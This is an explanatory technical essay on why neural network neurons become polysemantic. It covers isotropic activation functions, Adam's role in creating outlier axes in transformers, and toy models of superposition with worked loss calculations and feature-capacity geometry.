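This result complicates the idea that special axes lead to monosemantic neurons. Here, leaky ReLU made the axes special but pushed the activations away from them, and leaky ReLU is much closer than tanh to the activation functions in modern language models.

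The diagonal is harder to interpret in terms of features. In the earlier code with one neuron for French and one for recipes, a French recipe lies on the diagonal even though both neurons are monosemantic. Bird's plots show where whole activation vectors lie, so they can't directly show whether the feature directions match the axes.

### What isotropic functions cost and allow

Clustering might discard information that a network needs to reconstruct an image. In a preliminary comparison, Bird found that isotropic tanh always gave a lower reconstruction error than coordinate-wise tanh on standardized CIFAR images. The isotropic leaky ReLU also did better in every case he tried. On unstandardized images, the tanh results were mixed, and in one network with 32 neurons the coordinate-wise version had the lowest error of all.

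These results are consistent with clustering hurting performance, but they don't isolate that effect. Changing the activation function also changes how training proceeds, and Bird used one learning rate throughout without tuning it for either function. Reconstruction rewards keeping as much information as possible, so the advantage might not extend to classifiers or language models.

Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, used the rotation symmetry to simplify a layer's connections and then remove neurons. Any weight matrix W equals a rotation or reflection, times a diagonal matrix, times another rotation or reflection. Isotropic functions commute with rotations and reflections, so the neighboring layers can absorb both, leaving only the diagonal matrix. Each neuron in the layer then connects to exactly one neuron in the next.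 In an image classifier with a layer of 100 neurons, this rewrite changed the outputs by less than 0.001%, about what rounding errors would produce. Removing the 50 least important neurons afterward changed the outputs by 3 to 4%.

This illustrates the rotation argument. Two versions of the classifier behave identically but have entirely different neurons, so there is no fact about which neurons are polysemantic. Isotropic activation functions would therefore remove the reason for treating individual neurons as units, rather than make each neuron respond to a single feature. Researchers would have to find meaningful directions in some other way.

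It is unclear whether isotropic networks can perform as well as ordinary ones. Bird tested only plain multilayer networks, using isotropic tanh as a placeholder, and only sketched a version for transformers. He also notes that no general theorem guarantees that isotropic networks can approximate any reasonable function, as one does for ordinary networks.

### Mixed neurons on special axes

The architectural explanation is hard to reconcile with the neurons that made polysemanticity a puzzle. The neuron that responds to both citations and Korean text is in an MLP layer, so it has its own activation function, as does the neuron that responds to both cats and cars. If special axes were enough to align features with neurons, each of these neurons should respond to only one feature.

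Elhage and colleagues found the same thing in a toy model with ten features of differing importance and five hidden neurons, each with its own ReLU. When the features were present in most inputs, each neuron in the best solutions represented a single feature. As the features became sparser, more neurons became polysemantic, and some models contained both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. The neuron axes were equally special throughout, so something else must have caused the change.

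When this toy model could add constants to its hidden neurons, it kept them all positive. A ReLU leaves positive values unchanged, so the layer behaved as if it had no activation function. This weakness may matter for real networks too. A coordinate-wise function can make the axes special only to the extent that the network's activations reach its nonlinear part.

### Could these functions cause superposition?

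Bird more boldly suggests that at least one kind of superposition results from the choice of activation function and is not fundamental to neural networks, which would reverse the usual explanation. In several of his coordinate-wise networks, some beams lay along neither the axes nor the diagonals, and he thinks these may be superposed features. The isotropic networks had no such beams. He leaves open whether this fully describes superposition, and says that superposition in a network's weights might occur without any beams.

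His autoencoders can't establish much of this, because nobody knows which features these networks represent or whether there are more features than dimensions. A beam at an odd angle could be one feature with an unusual direction, or two features that usually occur together. A smooth cloud could contain many overlapping features. The 75% threshold also selects vectors dominated by a few neurons. A vector with all 18 neurons equally active would have only a third of its length in any one plane, so it would not appear in the plot.

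The claim is partly right, though. When only French is present in the pentagon example, subtracting 0.31 from each of the five readings and then applying a ReLU leaves 0.69 for French and zero for the rest. An isotropic function would multiply all five readings by the same number, so it couldn't remove the false ones and keep the true one. Elhage and colleagues likewise found that their toy models used superposition when the output had a ReLU but not when the whole model was linear.

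But that ReLU acts on the output. The layer that holds the overlapping features has no activation function and can be rotated freely. So superposition may depend on a coordinate-wise function somewhere in the network, but it doesn't depend on special axes in the layer where it occurs. With dense features, the same ReLU produced no superposition. In these models, the ReLU makes superposition useful by filtering out interference, and the sparsity of the features determines whether the network uses superposition. This is different from a bias that the activation function imposes regardless of the task.

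Bird's strongest evidence for such a bias is that tanh and leaky ReLU led to different arrangements on the same images. This suggests that activation functions influence the geometry of representations. It would also be unsurprising if training simply produced whichever arrangement the network's activation function could filter best.

A sharper test would be to train both kinds of network on synthetic data with more known, sparse features than neurons, and count how many features each network recovers. If isotropic networks recovered no more features than they have dimensions, Bird's claim would look much stronger. If they recovered more, superposition would be possible without coordinate-wise functions.

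## The Adam optimizer as a source of special axes

The architecture of a transformer gives the axes of its residual stream no special role. Yet in trained language models a few coordinates of the stream are far larger than the rest, and they are the same few for every input, so something in training must single them out. The main suspected cause is Adam, which most transformer developers use in some variant as their optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes.

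### How an optimizer can depend on the axes

Gradient descent multiplies the gradient g by a learning rate η and subtracts the result from the weights θ:

θ ← θ − ηg

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Here m̂ and v̂ are m and v corrected for starting at zero. Typical settings are β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. The squaring, the square root and the division act on each weight separately. Dividing by √v̂ makes a weight with consistently small gradients move about as fast as one with large gradients.

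Suppose two weights have the gradient (2, 1) and the learning rate is 0.1. Gradient descent changes them by (−0.2, −0.1). On Adam's first step, m̂ equals the gradient and v̂ equals its square, so each weight moves by 0.1 in the direction opposite its gradient, a change of (−0.1, −0.1).

The same problem can be described in rotated coordinates, using the earlier rotation that sends (a, b) to (0.6a − 0.8b, 0.8a + 0.6b). The gradient becomes (0.4, 2.2). Gradient descent takes the step (−0.04, −0.22), which is its old step rotated. Adam again takes the step (−0.1, −0.1), which is (−0.14, 0.02) in the original coordinates. The second weight now goes up instead of down, although only the coordinates have changed.

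*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) attributes Adam's dependence on the choice of axes to its squaring of each gradient coordinate, because squaring the coordinates and then rotating gives a different result from rotating first. Several other optimizers that treat coordinates separately, such as RMSProp and Adafactor, also depend on the axes, but a version of Adam that divides every weight's step by the same number does not.

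Singh also demonstrated the effect in transformers. He trained pairs of models that differed only by a rotation of the query and key vectors in each attention head, so both initially computed the same function. Gradient descent kept the models in each pair the same apart from rounding errors. With Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine their attention differed by 56%.

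So Adam can tell the axes from other directions. This doesn't yet imply that it puts large values on them, let alone features.

### The kurtosis test

Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a set of numbers are. It is the average fourth power of their deviations from the mean, divided by the square of their variance, and it equals 3 for a Gaussian distribution. Researchers can test for special axes by computing the kurtosis across the coordinates of the activation vector for a single token (a word or word fragment).

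If the axes aren't special, each feature should have a random direction. Drawing d numbers from one Gaussian and scaling the list to length 1 gives a random direction in d dimensions. A feature with value x₁ then contributes coordinates that look like Gaussian draws with variance x₁²/d. Sums of independent Gaussians are Gaussian, so the coordinates of the full activation vector should look like draws from a Gaussian with variance (x₁² + x₂² + …)/d. Their kurtosis, measured across the coordinates of one vector rather than across inputs, should be close to 3 regardless of how many features are active or how sparse they are. Averaging over many tokens makes the estimate more precise.

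A single large coordinate can greatly increase the kurtosis. If 1,280 coordinates follow a standard Gaussian and one of them is replaced by 20, the kurtosis rises from 3 to about 74. A random rotation spreads that 20 over all the coordinates, changing each by roughly 0.56, and the kurtosis returns to about 3.

A kurtosis well above 3 indicates special axes, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule them out. For example, if every feature had its own axis and the feature values were Gaussian, the kurtosis would also be 3. Some researchers subtract 3 and report "excess kurtosis", which is zero for a Gaussian.

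### Rotating the residual stream

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah introduced this test in *Privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* to follow up on Tim Dettmers's finding that some coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Their model had 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 dimensions. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its absolute value ever exceeded 6 in a batch of about 131,000 tokens. A typical layer had 20 to 60 such dimensions. The kurtosis was far above 3, but fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the same activations.

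They first suspected the normalization layers, which rescale the stream before each computation. The standard version subtracts the mean of the coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned number, so it depends on the axes. They replaced it with a version that doesn't subtract the mean and multiplies every coordinate by the same learned number. The new model performed just as well, but its tails were as heavy as before or slightly heavier.

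Another possible cause was rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, which might make it useful to keep large and small quantities in separate coordinates. If the trained model relied on this separation, rotating the residual stream should have raised the loss substantially. Multiplying every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream by a random rotation or its inverse raised the loss only slightly, by much less than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds.

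Rounding could still have mattered during training, so Elhage, Lasenby and Olah trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In the first, every layer applied the same rotation when it read from the stream and reversed it when it wrote back. In the second, every read and write had its own rotation. Both models learned as well as the original, so transformers can train properly without special axes in the stream.

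In both models, the kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3. In the model with the shared rotation, the heavy tails reappeared in the rotated coordinates that the layers worked in, while with independent rotations the tails in those coordinates were only slightly heavy. The large values therefore appear in the coordinates in which the layers store their weights, and they become extreme only when all the layers use the same coordinates.

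We would expect this if Adam were responsible, because Adam rescales the update for each stored weight. But Elhage, Lasenby and Olah blamed Adam only provisionally, because they had reached it by eliminating other causes, had not tried a different optimizer, and could not rule out a mechanism nobody had thought of.

### Replacing Adam

A later experiment compared Adam with gradient descent plus momentum in a 12-million-parameter language model trained on simple children's stories. Gradient descent plus momentum follows a running average of the gradient but doesn't rescale each weight's update. With Adam, the excess kurtosis of the residual stream rose above 100, while with momentum alone it stayed near zero throughout training. The model trained without Adam needed about 16 times as many steps but reached the same final loss, so the difference in kurtosis can't be explained by that model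 having learned less.

In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in a larger model and designed an optimizer to remove the effect. Their optimizer, OrthoAdam, multiplies each gradient by a fixed random rotation, computes Adam's averages and step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. It keeps Adam's rescaling but applies it along axes unrelated to the model's own. They compared it with other optimizers on a 130-million-parameter version of GPT-2, using perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts better.

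| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (only the average of squared gradients) | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| Gradient descent with momentum, trained 8 times as long | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| Gradient descent without momentum, trained 8 times as long | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

OrthoAdam nearly matches Adam's perplexity without the large values, so fast training does not require them. The RMSProp result suggests that the average of squared gradients is enough to produce them.

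He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, weakened Adam's rescaling instead of removing it, by raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵. If two weights have gradients of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁶, Adam's first step is almost equal for both with the smaller ε. With the larger ε, the second weight moves only about a tenth as far as the first, which is a little closer to gradient descent. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this change reduced the peak kurtosis from over 600 to under 10, although training became noticeably slower. They also tested SOAP, which runs Adam in coordinates derived from the gradients. In a 125-million-parameter model, SOAP reduced the kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and improved the perplexity. They define kurtosis differently, with a minimum of 1, so their numbers aren't comparable with the others here.

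### Adam is not the only cause

The table shows OrthoAdam under favorable conditions. All five models had normalization layers with a single learned scale and a modified softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights. The modification lets an attention head put little weight on every token, whereas ordinary softmax forces the weights to add up to 1. When Kaul and colleagues used OrthoAdam with ordinary softmax, the kurtosis was 323. With the modified softmax and a separate normalization scale for each coordinate, the kurtosis was between 188 and 381.

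Normalization's effect makes sense because a separate scale for each coordinate gives the architecture special axes. Softmax's effect is more puzzling. Softmax acts on attention scores, which don't change when the whole stream is rotated, so the rotation argument doesn't explain why it matters. In longer training runs with OrthoAdam and ordinary softmax, most of the remaining excess was at the first token of each text, where attention heads tend to put unneeded weight.

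Muon, a newer optimizer, allows a similar comparison at a larger scale. It factors a weight matrix's averaged gradient as UΣVᵀ, where Σ is a diagonal matrix of singular values, and uses UVᵀ as the step. If the gradient is rotated, the step rotates with it, so Muon doesn't favor any axes. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam, 1,575 with Muon when Adam still trained the embeddings, and 361 when Muon trained the embeddings too.

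Excess kurtosis fell to 0.04 only when Park and colleagues gave each normalization layer a single scale and added learned matrices next to the embeddings to spread large values across dimensions. That model still used Adam for its embeddings. So even a small part of the network can bring back the large values, and removing Adam everywhere doesn't guarantee that they disappear.

The choice of optimizer seems to matter less during fine-tuning. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared models fine-tuned with Adam to models fine-tuned with Muon on eight benchmarks. Activation kurtosis was lower with Muon on four, slightly lower with Adam on two, and about equal on the other two. This could be because pre-training had already established the special axes.

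### Large values and meanings

All these experiments measure the size of activations in the residual stream, but polysemanticity concerns what the activations respond to. A coordinate that equals 20 for every token would produce a kurtosis of about 74 for each token without responding to anything in the input. Real outliers may be more like this coordinate than like clean features. Kaul and colleagues suspect that the outlier coordinates are artifacts of the optimizer and represent no meaningful feature, because the same coordinates are large whatever the input.

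In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested the separate question of whether the axes carry meaning, using 12 language models. For a property such as the grammaticality of a sentence or the pleasantness of a word, they picked the coordinate of the residual stream that correlated with it best, then measured the correlation on new text. They repeated this after randomly rotating the stream. If the axes had no special relation to meaning, the rotations should have made no difference.

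The original coordinates did better for all five groups of properties, but the average gain in correlation was only 0.018 to 0.054. A rotation fitted to the properties did much better than the original coordinates, and one rotation fitted to all 16 tasks at once worked about as well as separate ones. So training had not aligned the coordinates with a set of axes that matched these properties far more closely.

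The advantage of the original axes was close to zero before training. In a related comparison, de Varda and colleagues measured how well the coordinates of two independently trained models matched. The gap between original and rotated axes grew from about 0.003 to 0.014 during training, with most of the increase coming late. They suggest Adam might be responsible, because it separately rescales the weights that carry each MLP neuron's output to each coordinate of the stream. A coordinate fed mainly by a few neurons could then reflect what those neurons respond to. This is plausible, but they didn't vary the optimizer, so anything else that changes during training could also explain the increase.

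Adam therefore has a large and well-established effect on the size of activations, but its effect on their meaning is at most modest and has not been isolated.

The activation function already makes the MLP neurons' axes special. If Adam also aligns features with those axes, replacing it with gradient descent or Muon should make the neurons more polysemantic, even with the same architecture, width and data. A shortage of neurons alone wouldn't explain such an increase, since changing the optimizer doesn't change the number of neurons.

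No published study appears to have tested this prediction in MLP neurons. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers a related subject, but it measures things such as how well features survive corrupted inputs and how evenly activations spread over different directions. That spread stays the same under any rotation of the activations, so it can't show whether features line up with neurons. A direct test would train the same model with each optimizer to the same loss and compare how many unrelated things its MLP neurons respond to, with random directions as a control.

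Such a test could show that Adam reduces polysemanticity, but not that it prevents it. Polysemantic neurons are common in transformers even though most developers train these models with Adam or a close relative.

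## More sparse features than neurons

A layer that represents more features than it has neurons will have polysemantic neurons, even if the activation function and the optimizer both favor aligning features with individual neurons. On this account, polysemanticity is a by-product of compression. When features share dimensions, the network makes errors if several of them occur together, but it can represent features that it would otherwise have to drop. If the features are rare enough, these errors increase the loss less than dropping features would.

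### A network that only compresses

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with a toy model whose only task is to squeeze n feature values through m hidden dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and then reconstruct them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature has one column of W, written wᵢ, which is its direction in the hidden layer. The model is "tied", meaning that it reads each feature along the same direction it used to write it. Multiplying out the two steps gives the reading for one feature:

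x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩xⱼ + bᵢ)

The sum over the other features is the interference, and bᵢ is a constant that training can use to cancel some of it.

The data were synthetic. Each feature was independently zero with a fixed probability, its sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The loss weights each feature's squared error by an importance Iᵢ:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

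The importances reflect that some features help a real network much more than others. In the smallest of the main experiments, with 20 features and 5 dimensions, each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before it, so the tenth counted about 4% as much as the first. Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity and the importances, and trained larger models with 80 features in 20 dimensions and 400 features in 30.

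A version trained without the ReLU always kept the m most important features, gave each its own dimension and dropped the rest, however sparse the features were. The ReLU version did the same when the features were dense. As they became sparser, it represented more features than it had dimensions, and the less important features were the first to share dimensions.

A model with two dimensions for five features arranged them differently depending on how sparse they were. When the features were dense, the model put the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the others. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the model stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions and dropped the fifth. At 90%, it arranged all five as a pentagon. Each feature therefore gets its own dimension, shares dimensions with other features, or has a vector of almost zero length, which means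 the model doesn't represent it.

Sparse features can also appear to share dimensions because training stopped too early. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a replication with 20 features in 20 dimensions, so no feature had to share a dimension. After 1,500 training steps, about 8% of the features seemed to be in superposition at 95% sparsity, and 82% at 99%. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension. A rare feature appears in few training batches, so its direction takes longer to settle. Any count of shared features at high sparsity therefore needs to be checked with longer training.

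### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case shows why sparsity matters. Suppose there are two independent features and one hidden dimension. Each feature is on (1) with probability p and off (0) otherwise.

The model could represent one feature perfectly and always output zero for the other. Its error is then 1 whenever the dropped feature is on, which happens with probability p, so the expected squared error is p.

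The model could instead store the features in opposite directions, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, so that h = x₁ − x₂. ReLU(h) gives the first feature and ReLU(−h) gives the second. Both readings are right if at most one feature is on. If both are on, they cancel, so h is zero and the model misses both. This happens with probability p² and gives an error of 2, so the expected error is 2p².

At p = 0.05, dropping a feature adds 0.05 to the loss, while sharing adds 0.005. Sharing gives the lower loss whenever p is below 1/2.

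Shi and colleagues, who work through the same example, point out that predicting the dropped feature's mean, p, instead of zero lowers the expected error to p(1 − p), or 0.0475 at p = 0.05. The break-even point is then p = 1/3, where p(1 − p) = 2p². The toy model can predict the mean by using its constant b.

But the shared code can use a constant too. When h is zero, the features are either both off or both on, so a small positive reading is a compromise between the two. At p = 0.4, dropping a feature and predicting its mean gives a loss of 0.24. Sharing gives a loss of 0.32 without a constant, but only 0.22 with the best constant and slightly shorter directions to match. With this change, the break-even point returns to 1/2. So details of the decoder affect the exact threshold but not the large advantage of sharing when features are rare.

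But the ReLU is essential. Each feature contributes half of the variance of h = x₁ − x₂, so the best linear decoder explains only half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are. With the ReLU, this share is 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 95% at p = 0.05 and approaches 100% as p shrinks.

Whether the two features should share a dimension also depends on their relative importance. If errors on the second feature count only a tenth as much as errors on the first, dropping the second adds 0.1p to the loss and sharing adds 1.1p², so sharing gives a lower loss only if p is below 1/11. At p = 0.2, the model should ignore the second feature. If the second feature is instead ten times as important as the first, the model should use the dimension only for the second feature at p = 0.2 and drop the first.

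Elhage and colleagues mapped these outcomes by training ten models at each combination of sparsity and relative importance, with importance ranging from 0.1 to 10. The map has a region for each of the three outcomes, and most boundaries are sharp. They compare these sharp changes to phase changes in physics, such as freezing. The best arrangement switches suddenly when its loss rises above that of a quite different arrangement.

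### Three features in a plane

With two dimensions and three equally important features, the model can place the feature directions 120 degrees apart, so the inner product of any two is −1/2. If only the first feature is active, with value t, the three readings before the ReLU are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU sets both negative readings to zero, so the reconstruction is exact for any t.

If two features are active with the same value t, the model recovers the right features but gives each a value of t/2. If all three are equally active, their directions add up to zero. The hidden vector is then the same as for an empty input, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart.

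The values come out halved because the decoder is simple, just one matrix followed by a ReLU. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* shows, with three colors stored in this way, that if at most two features are active, the hidden vector exactly determines all the values. A more complex decoder could therefore recover them.

For on-off features, the triangle's expected error is 1.5p²(1 − p) + 3p³, because two active features cause an error of 0.5 and three cause an error of 3. Giving one feature its own dimension and storing the other two as an opposite pair has an expected error of 2p². At p = 0.05, the expected errors are 0.0039 for the triangle and 0.005 for the alternative. The triangle has the lower expected error only when p is below 1/3. This illustrates how sparsity affects the arrangement of features that share dimensions, as well as their number.

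The pentagon from the earlier example depends more on the constants, because each feature interferes positively with its two nearest neighbors, at 0.31. A constant of −0.45 and slightly longer directions remove this interference when one feature is fully on, and still reconstruct that feature's value as 1. But weaker values shrink. A feature at 0.5 is reconstructed as 0.28, and one below 0.31 is reconstructed as 0.

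### How much of a dimension a feature gets

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure sharing with a quantity they call feature capacity:

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²

The sum includes the feature's own term. If wᵢ is at right angles to every other direction, only that term remains and the capacity is 1. Two opposite directions of equal length each have a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In the pentagon, the squared inner products are 1, 0.10, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.10, which add up to 2.5, so each feature has a capacity of 2/5. A dropped feature has a capacity of zero.

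The capacities of all features add up to at most the width. To see why, let F be the matrix Σⱼ wⱼwⱼᵀ, so that the denominator above equals wᵢᵀFwᵢ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives Cᵢ ≤ wᵢᵀF⁺wᵢ, where F⁺ is the pseudoinverse of F. Adding up the right-hand sides gives the rank of F, which is at most m. The five features of the pentagon use exactly 5 × 2/5 = 2 dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues introduced the same quantity as "feature dimensionality" and measured it in their models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. The values clustered at a few fractions, each of which corresponds to a shape:

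| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Opposite pairs were the best arrangement over a wide range of sparsity. Larger models combined several of these shapes in subspaces at right angles to each other, so features in one shape did not interfere with those in another. For example, five features in three dimensions formed a triangle and an opposite pair, which together use 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3 dimensions.

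This regularity partly follows from the mathematics of capacity. Scherlis and colleagues proved that when the capacities add up to the full width, the features must form blocks at right angles to each other, with the directions in each block spread evenly in a precise sense. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result by a different route and uses it to classify the shapes found in toy models.

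Real features differ in frequency and importance, which distorts the shapes. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature of a pentagon more common, the other four moved away from it. When they made it rarer, the others moved closer, and once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the model dropped it and rearranged the remaining four into two opposite pairs. Elhage and colleagues suspected the neat geometry was partly specific to their toy model, and it is probably the result least likely to carry over to a language model.

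### When sharing pays

In most of these experiments, researchers have to train the network to find the best arrangement. Scherlis and colleagues designed a toy model whose best arrangement they could work out exactly. Its target is the weighted sum of squares y = Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², where xᵢ is the value of feature i and vᵢ is its importance. The network has fewer neurons than features. Each neuron squares a weighted sum of the features, and the output is the sum of these squares plus a constant.

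If two features share a neuron with weights a and a, its output is a²x₁² + a²x₂² + 2a²x₁x₂. The squares are what the target needs, and the product is an error that arises only when both features are nonzero. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss, with the best constant, is

(k − 1) Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²

where k is the kurtosis of the feature values across inputs. The left-hand sum penalizes features that the network represents too weakly or too strongly, and the right-hand sum penalizes overlap. A higher kurtosis makes omissions more expensive relative to overlap.

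With two equally important features (v = 1) and one neuron, keeping one feature and dropping the other gives a loss of k − 1. Sharing the neuron equally gives a loss of 4(k − 1)/(k + 1) with the best choice of a. Sharing therefore gives a lower loss exactly when the kurtosis k is above 3, the value for a Gaussian.

If a feature equals 1 or −1 with probability p/2 each, and 0 otherwise, its average square and average fourth power are both p. Its kurtosis is therefore p/p² = 1/p, which rises as the feature becomes sparser. At p = 0.5 the kurtosis is 2, and the loss is 1.33 from sharing and 1 from dropping a feature. At p = 0.05 the kurtosis is 20, and the loss is 3.6 from sharing and 19 from dropping a feature. The two losses are equal at p = 1/3.

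Scherlis and colleagues consider many features of different importance and compare how much the loss falls when each feature gets a little more capacity. If the kurtosis is above 3, each increase in capacity helps a feature less than the one before, so it makes sense to spread capacity across features. Each increase helps more than the last when the kurtosis is below 3, so the best allocation gives a feature either full capacity or none.

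In the first case, features share dimensions if their importance lies between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ, where k is the kurtosis and λ is a cutoff that depends on the width and on the other features. Features above this range each get a full dimension, and features below it get none. Among the features that share dimensions, the most important can matter up to 9.5 times as much as the least important at a kurtosis of 20, but only 1.5 times as much at a kurtosis of 4.

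Sharing in this model depends on heavy tails, and sparsity is just one way to produce them. A feature with a Laplace distribution is almost never exactly zero, but its kurtosis is 6, so such features should also share. The kurtosis threshold of 3 is specific to this loss and to squared activations. Scherlis and colleagues also trained versions with ReLU and with GELU, a smoothed relative of ReLU, and got maps of the same general shape. These maps had an abrupt switch between dropped and dedicated features at low sparsity and a zone of sharing at high sparsity.

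### Features that occur together

The features so far have all been independent, but real features are not. "Christmas" and "December" often occur in the same text, while Korean and HTTP requests rarely do.

The two-feature example extends to this case. If both features are on with probability q, storing them in opposite directions gives an expected loss of 2q, because it fails only when both are on. Another option is to store both features in the same direction, with w₁ = w₂ = 1/√2. Each reading is then half the sum of the two features. It is exact when both are on or both are off, and wrong by 0.5 for each feature when only one is on, so the expected loss is p − q. The table shows the losses for p = 0.05, without constants.

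| How often the features occur together | Keep one, drop the other | Opposite directions | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| As often as chance predicts | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0475 |
| 60% of the time | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Always | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |

Elhage and colleagues found the same tendencies in trained models. Features that never occurred together ended up in opposite directions, while those that always occurred together ended up at right angles if there was room and side by side if there wasn't. With even less room, or when features were less sparse, the model merged pairs of features that always occurred together and represented only their combination.

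Features can merge even when they are uncorrelated. In a comment on the work of Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath, a researcher at DeepMind, exactly solved the model with two features, one dimension and no constants. He found an outcome they had missed, which he called the "confused feature" regime. When two independent features are both important and not very sparse, the best solution gives them nearly the same direction, with weights of about 1/√2. Common features often coincide by chance, which raises the loss for opposite directions. For on-off features that are each on half of the time, the loss is 0.5 with opposite directions and 0.25 with the same direction.

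A hidden dimension that merges two features would look polysemantic, but the model does not represent an extra feature, because it can no longer distinguish the two, as in the earlier example with A, B, C and D.

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues replaced the synthetic features with real word statistics. They divided Wikipedia text into chunks, recorded which of 10,000 common words each chunk contained, and trained the same tied autoencoder to reconstruct these lists through a much narrower layer. The features are still known in advance, but their correlations come from real text.

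In this setting interference can help. The trained model gave "December" and "Christmas" overlapping directions, so the presence of one raised the reading for the other, and the raised reading was usually correct. The clearest case is "Beatles", which the model reconstructed very poorly when it was the only word in the input. But in 81% of the chunks that contained it, the surrounding words improved the reconstruction. When similar words occurred without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative constant mostly suppressed the false reading.

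The twelve months formed a circle, in which each month overlapped with the months it tends to occur with. A linear decoder could recover all of them almost perfectly, even though no two months were at right angles. In the on-off example, by contrast, a linear decoder never explained more than half of the variance. In a model with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found that a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words reasonably well, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder.

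Such helpful overlap was strongest in narrow layers and in models trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Prieto and colleagues attribute this to the size of the weights. A model that relies on the ReLU to filter out interference needs a direction of length about 1 for every feature, so its squared weights add up to roughly the number of features. The squared weights add up to only m if the model instead projects the data onto the m patterns of co-occurrence that explain most of the variance. In a model with 200 dimensions, words clustered by topic. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions but came back when the researchers added weight decay.

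A circle of directions doesn't prove a shortage, though. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to output where one American city lies relative to another. The cities formed a map inside the network because it had learned to represent each city's two coordinates. No cities were correlated in the data, and the map would exist even if the network had plenty of room. Ivanov and colleagues similarly distinguish features that share dimensions to save space from features that share a subspace because they are related, like the days of the week.

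The distinction between helpful and harmful overlap matters for polysemantic neurons. Most people would see a neuron that responds to both "December" and "Christmas" as a neuron for winter holidays. The puzzling neurons mix things like cat faces and car fronts. If a shortage of neurons causes this mixing, the mixed features should seldom occur together. There is no reason to expect this if the cause is that feature directions are arbitrary.

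The known examples fit the prediction, but they are weak evidence for it. If two independent features each occur in 1% of inputs, they occur together in 0.01%, so nearly any two rare features will seldom occur together. A test would have to check whether features that share a neuron occur together less often than random pairs of equally rare features.

### What happens as the layer gets wider

If features share dimensions because there are too few dimensions, adding more should reduce the sharing. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) tested this at a larger scale, with 10,000 equally important and equally common features, of which 50 on average were active at once.

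Narrow layers represented some features with directions of substantial length and gave the others almost no length, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. As the researchers widened the layer, it represented more features, until at a critical width it represented all of them. The layer always represented more features than it had dimensions, and the number of represented features per dimension was highest around the critical width.

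A somewhat wider layer can have more features per dimension than a narrow one, because the model uses the new dimensions to represent features it had been dropping. Extra width reduces the number of features per dimension only past the critical width. A study that widened a network slightly and found just as much mixing would therefore not refute the shortage explanation.

The critical width grows roughly in proportion to E log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active at once. It depends much more on E than on n. With n at 10,000, doubling E from 50 to 100 would raise it by about 70%, while keeping E at 50 and doubling n to 20,000 would raise it by only about 13%.

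The loss follows the same pattern as in the two-feature example. Well below the critical width, most of the loss comes from dropped features and grows in proportion to E, just as dropping one feature gave a loss of p. Well above the critical width, most of the loss comes from interference. It grows roughly with E², just as sharing gave a loss of 2p², and falls in proportion to the width. When Guo and colleagues made some features more common than others, the model represented the common ones first and gave them more space. This change raised the critical width but lowered the loss.

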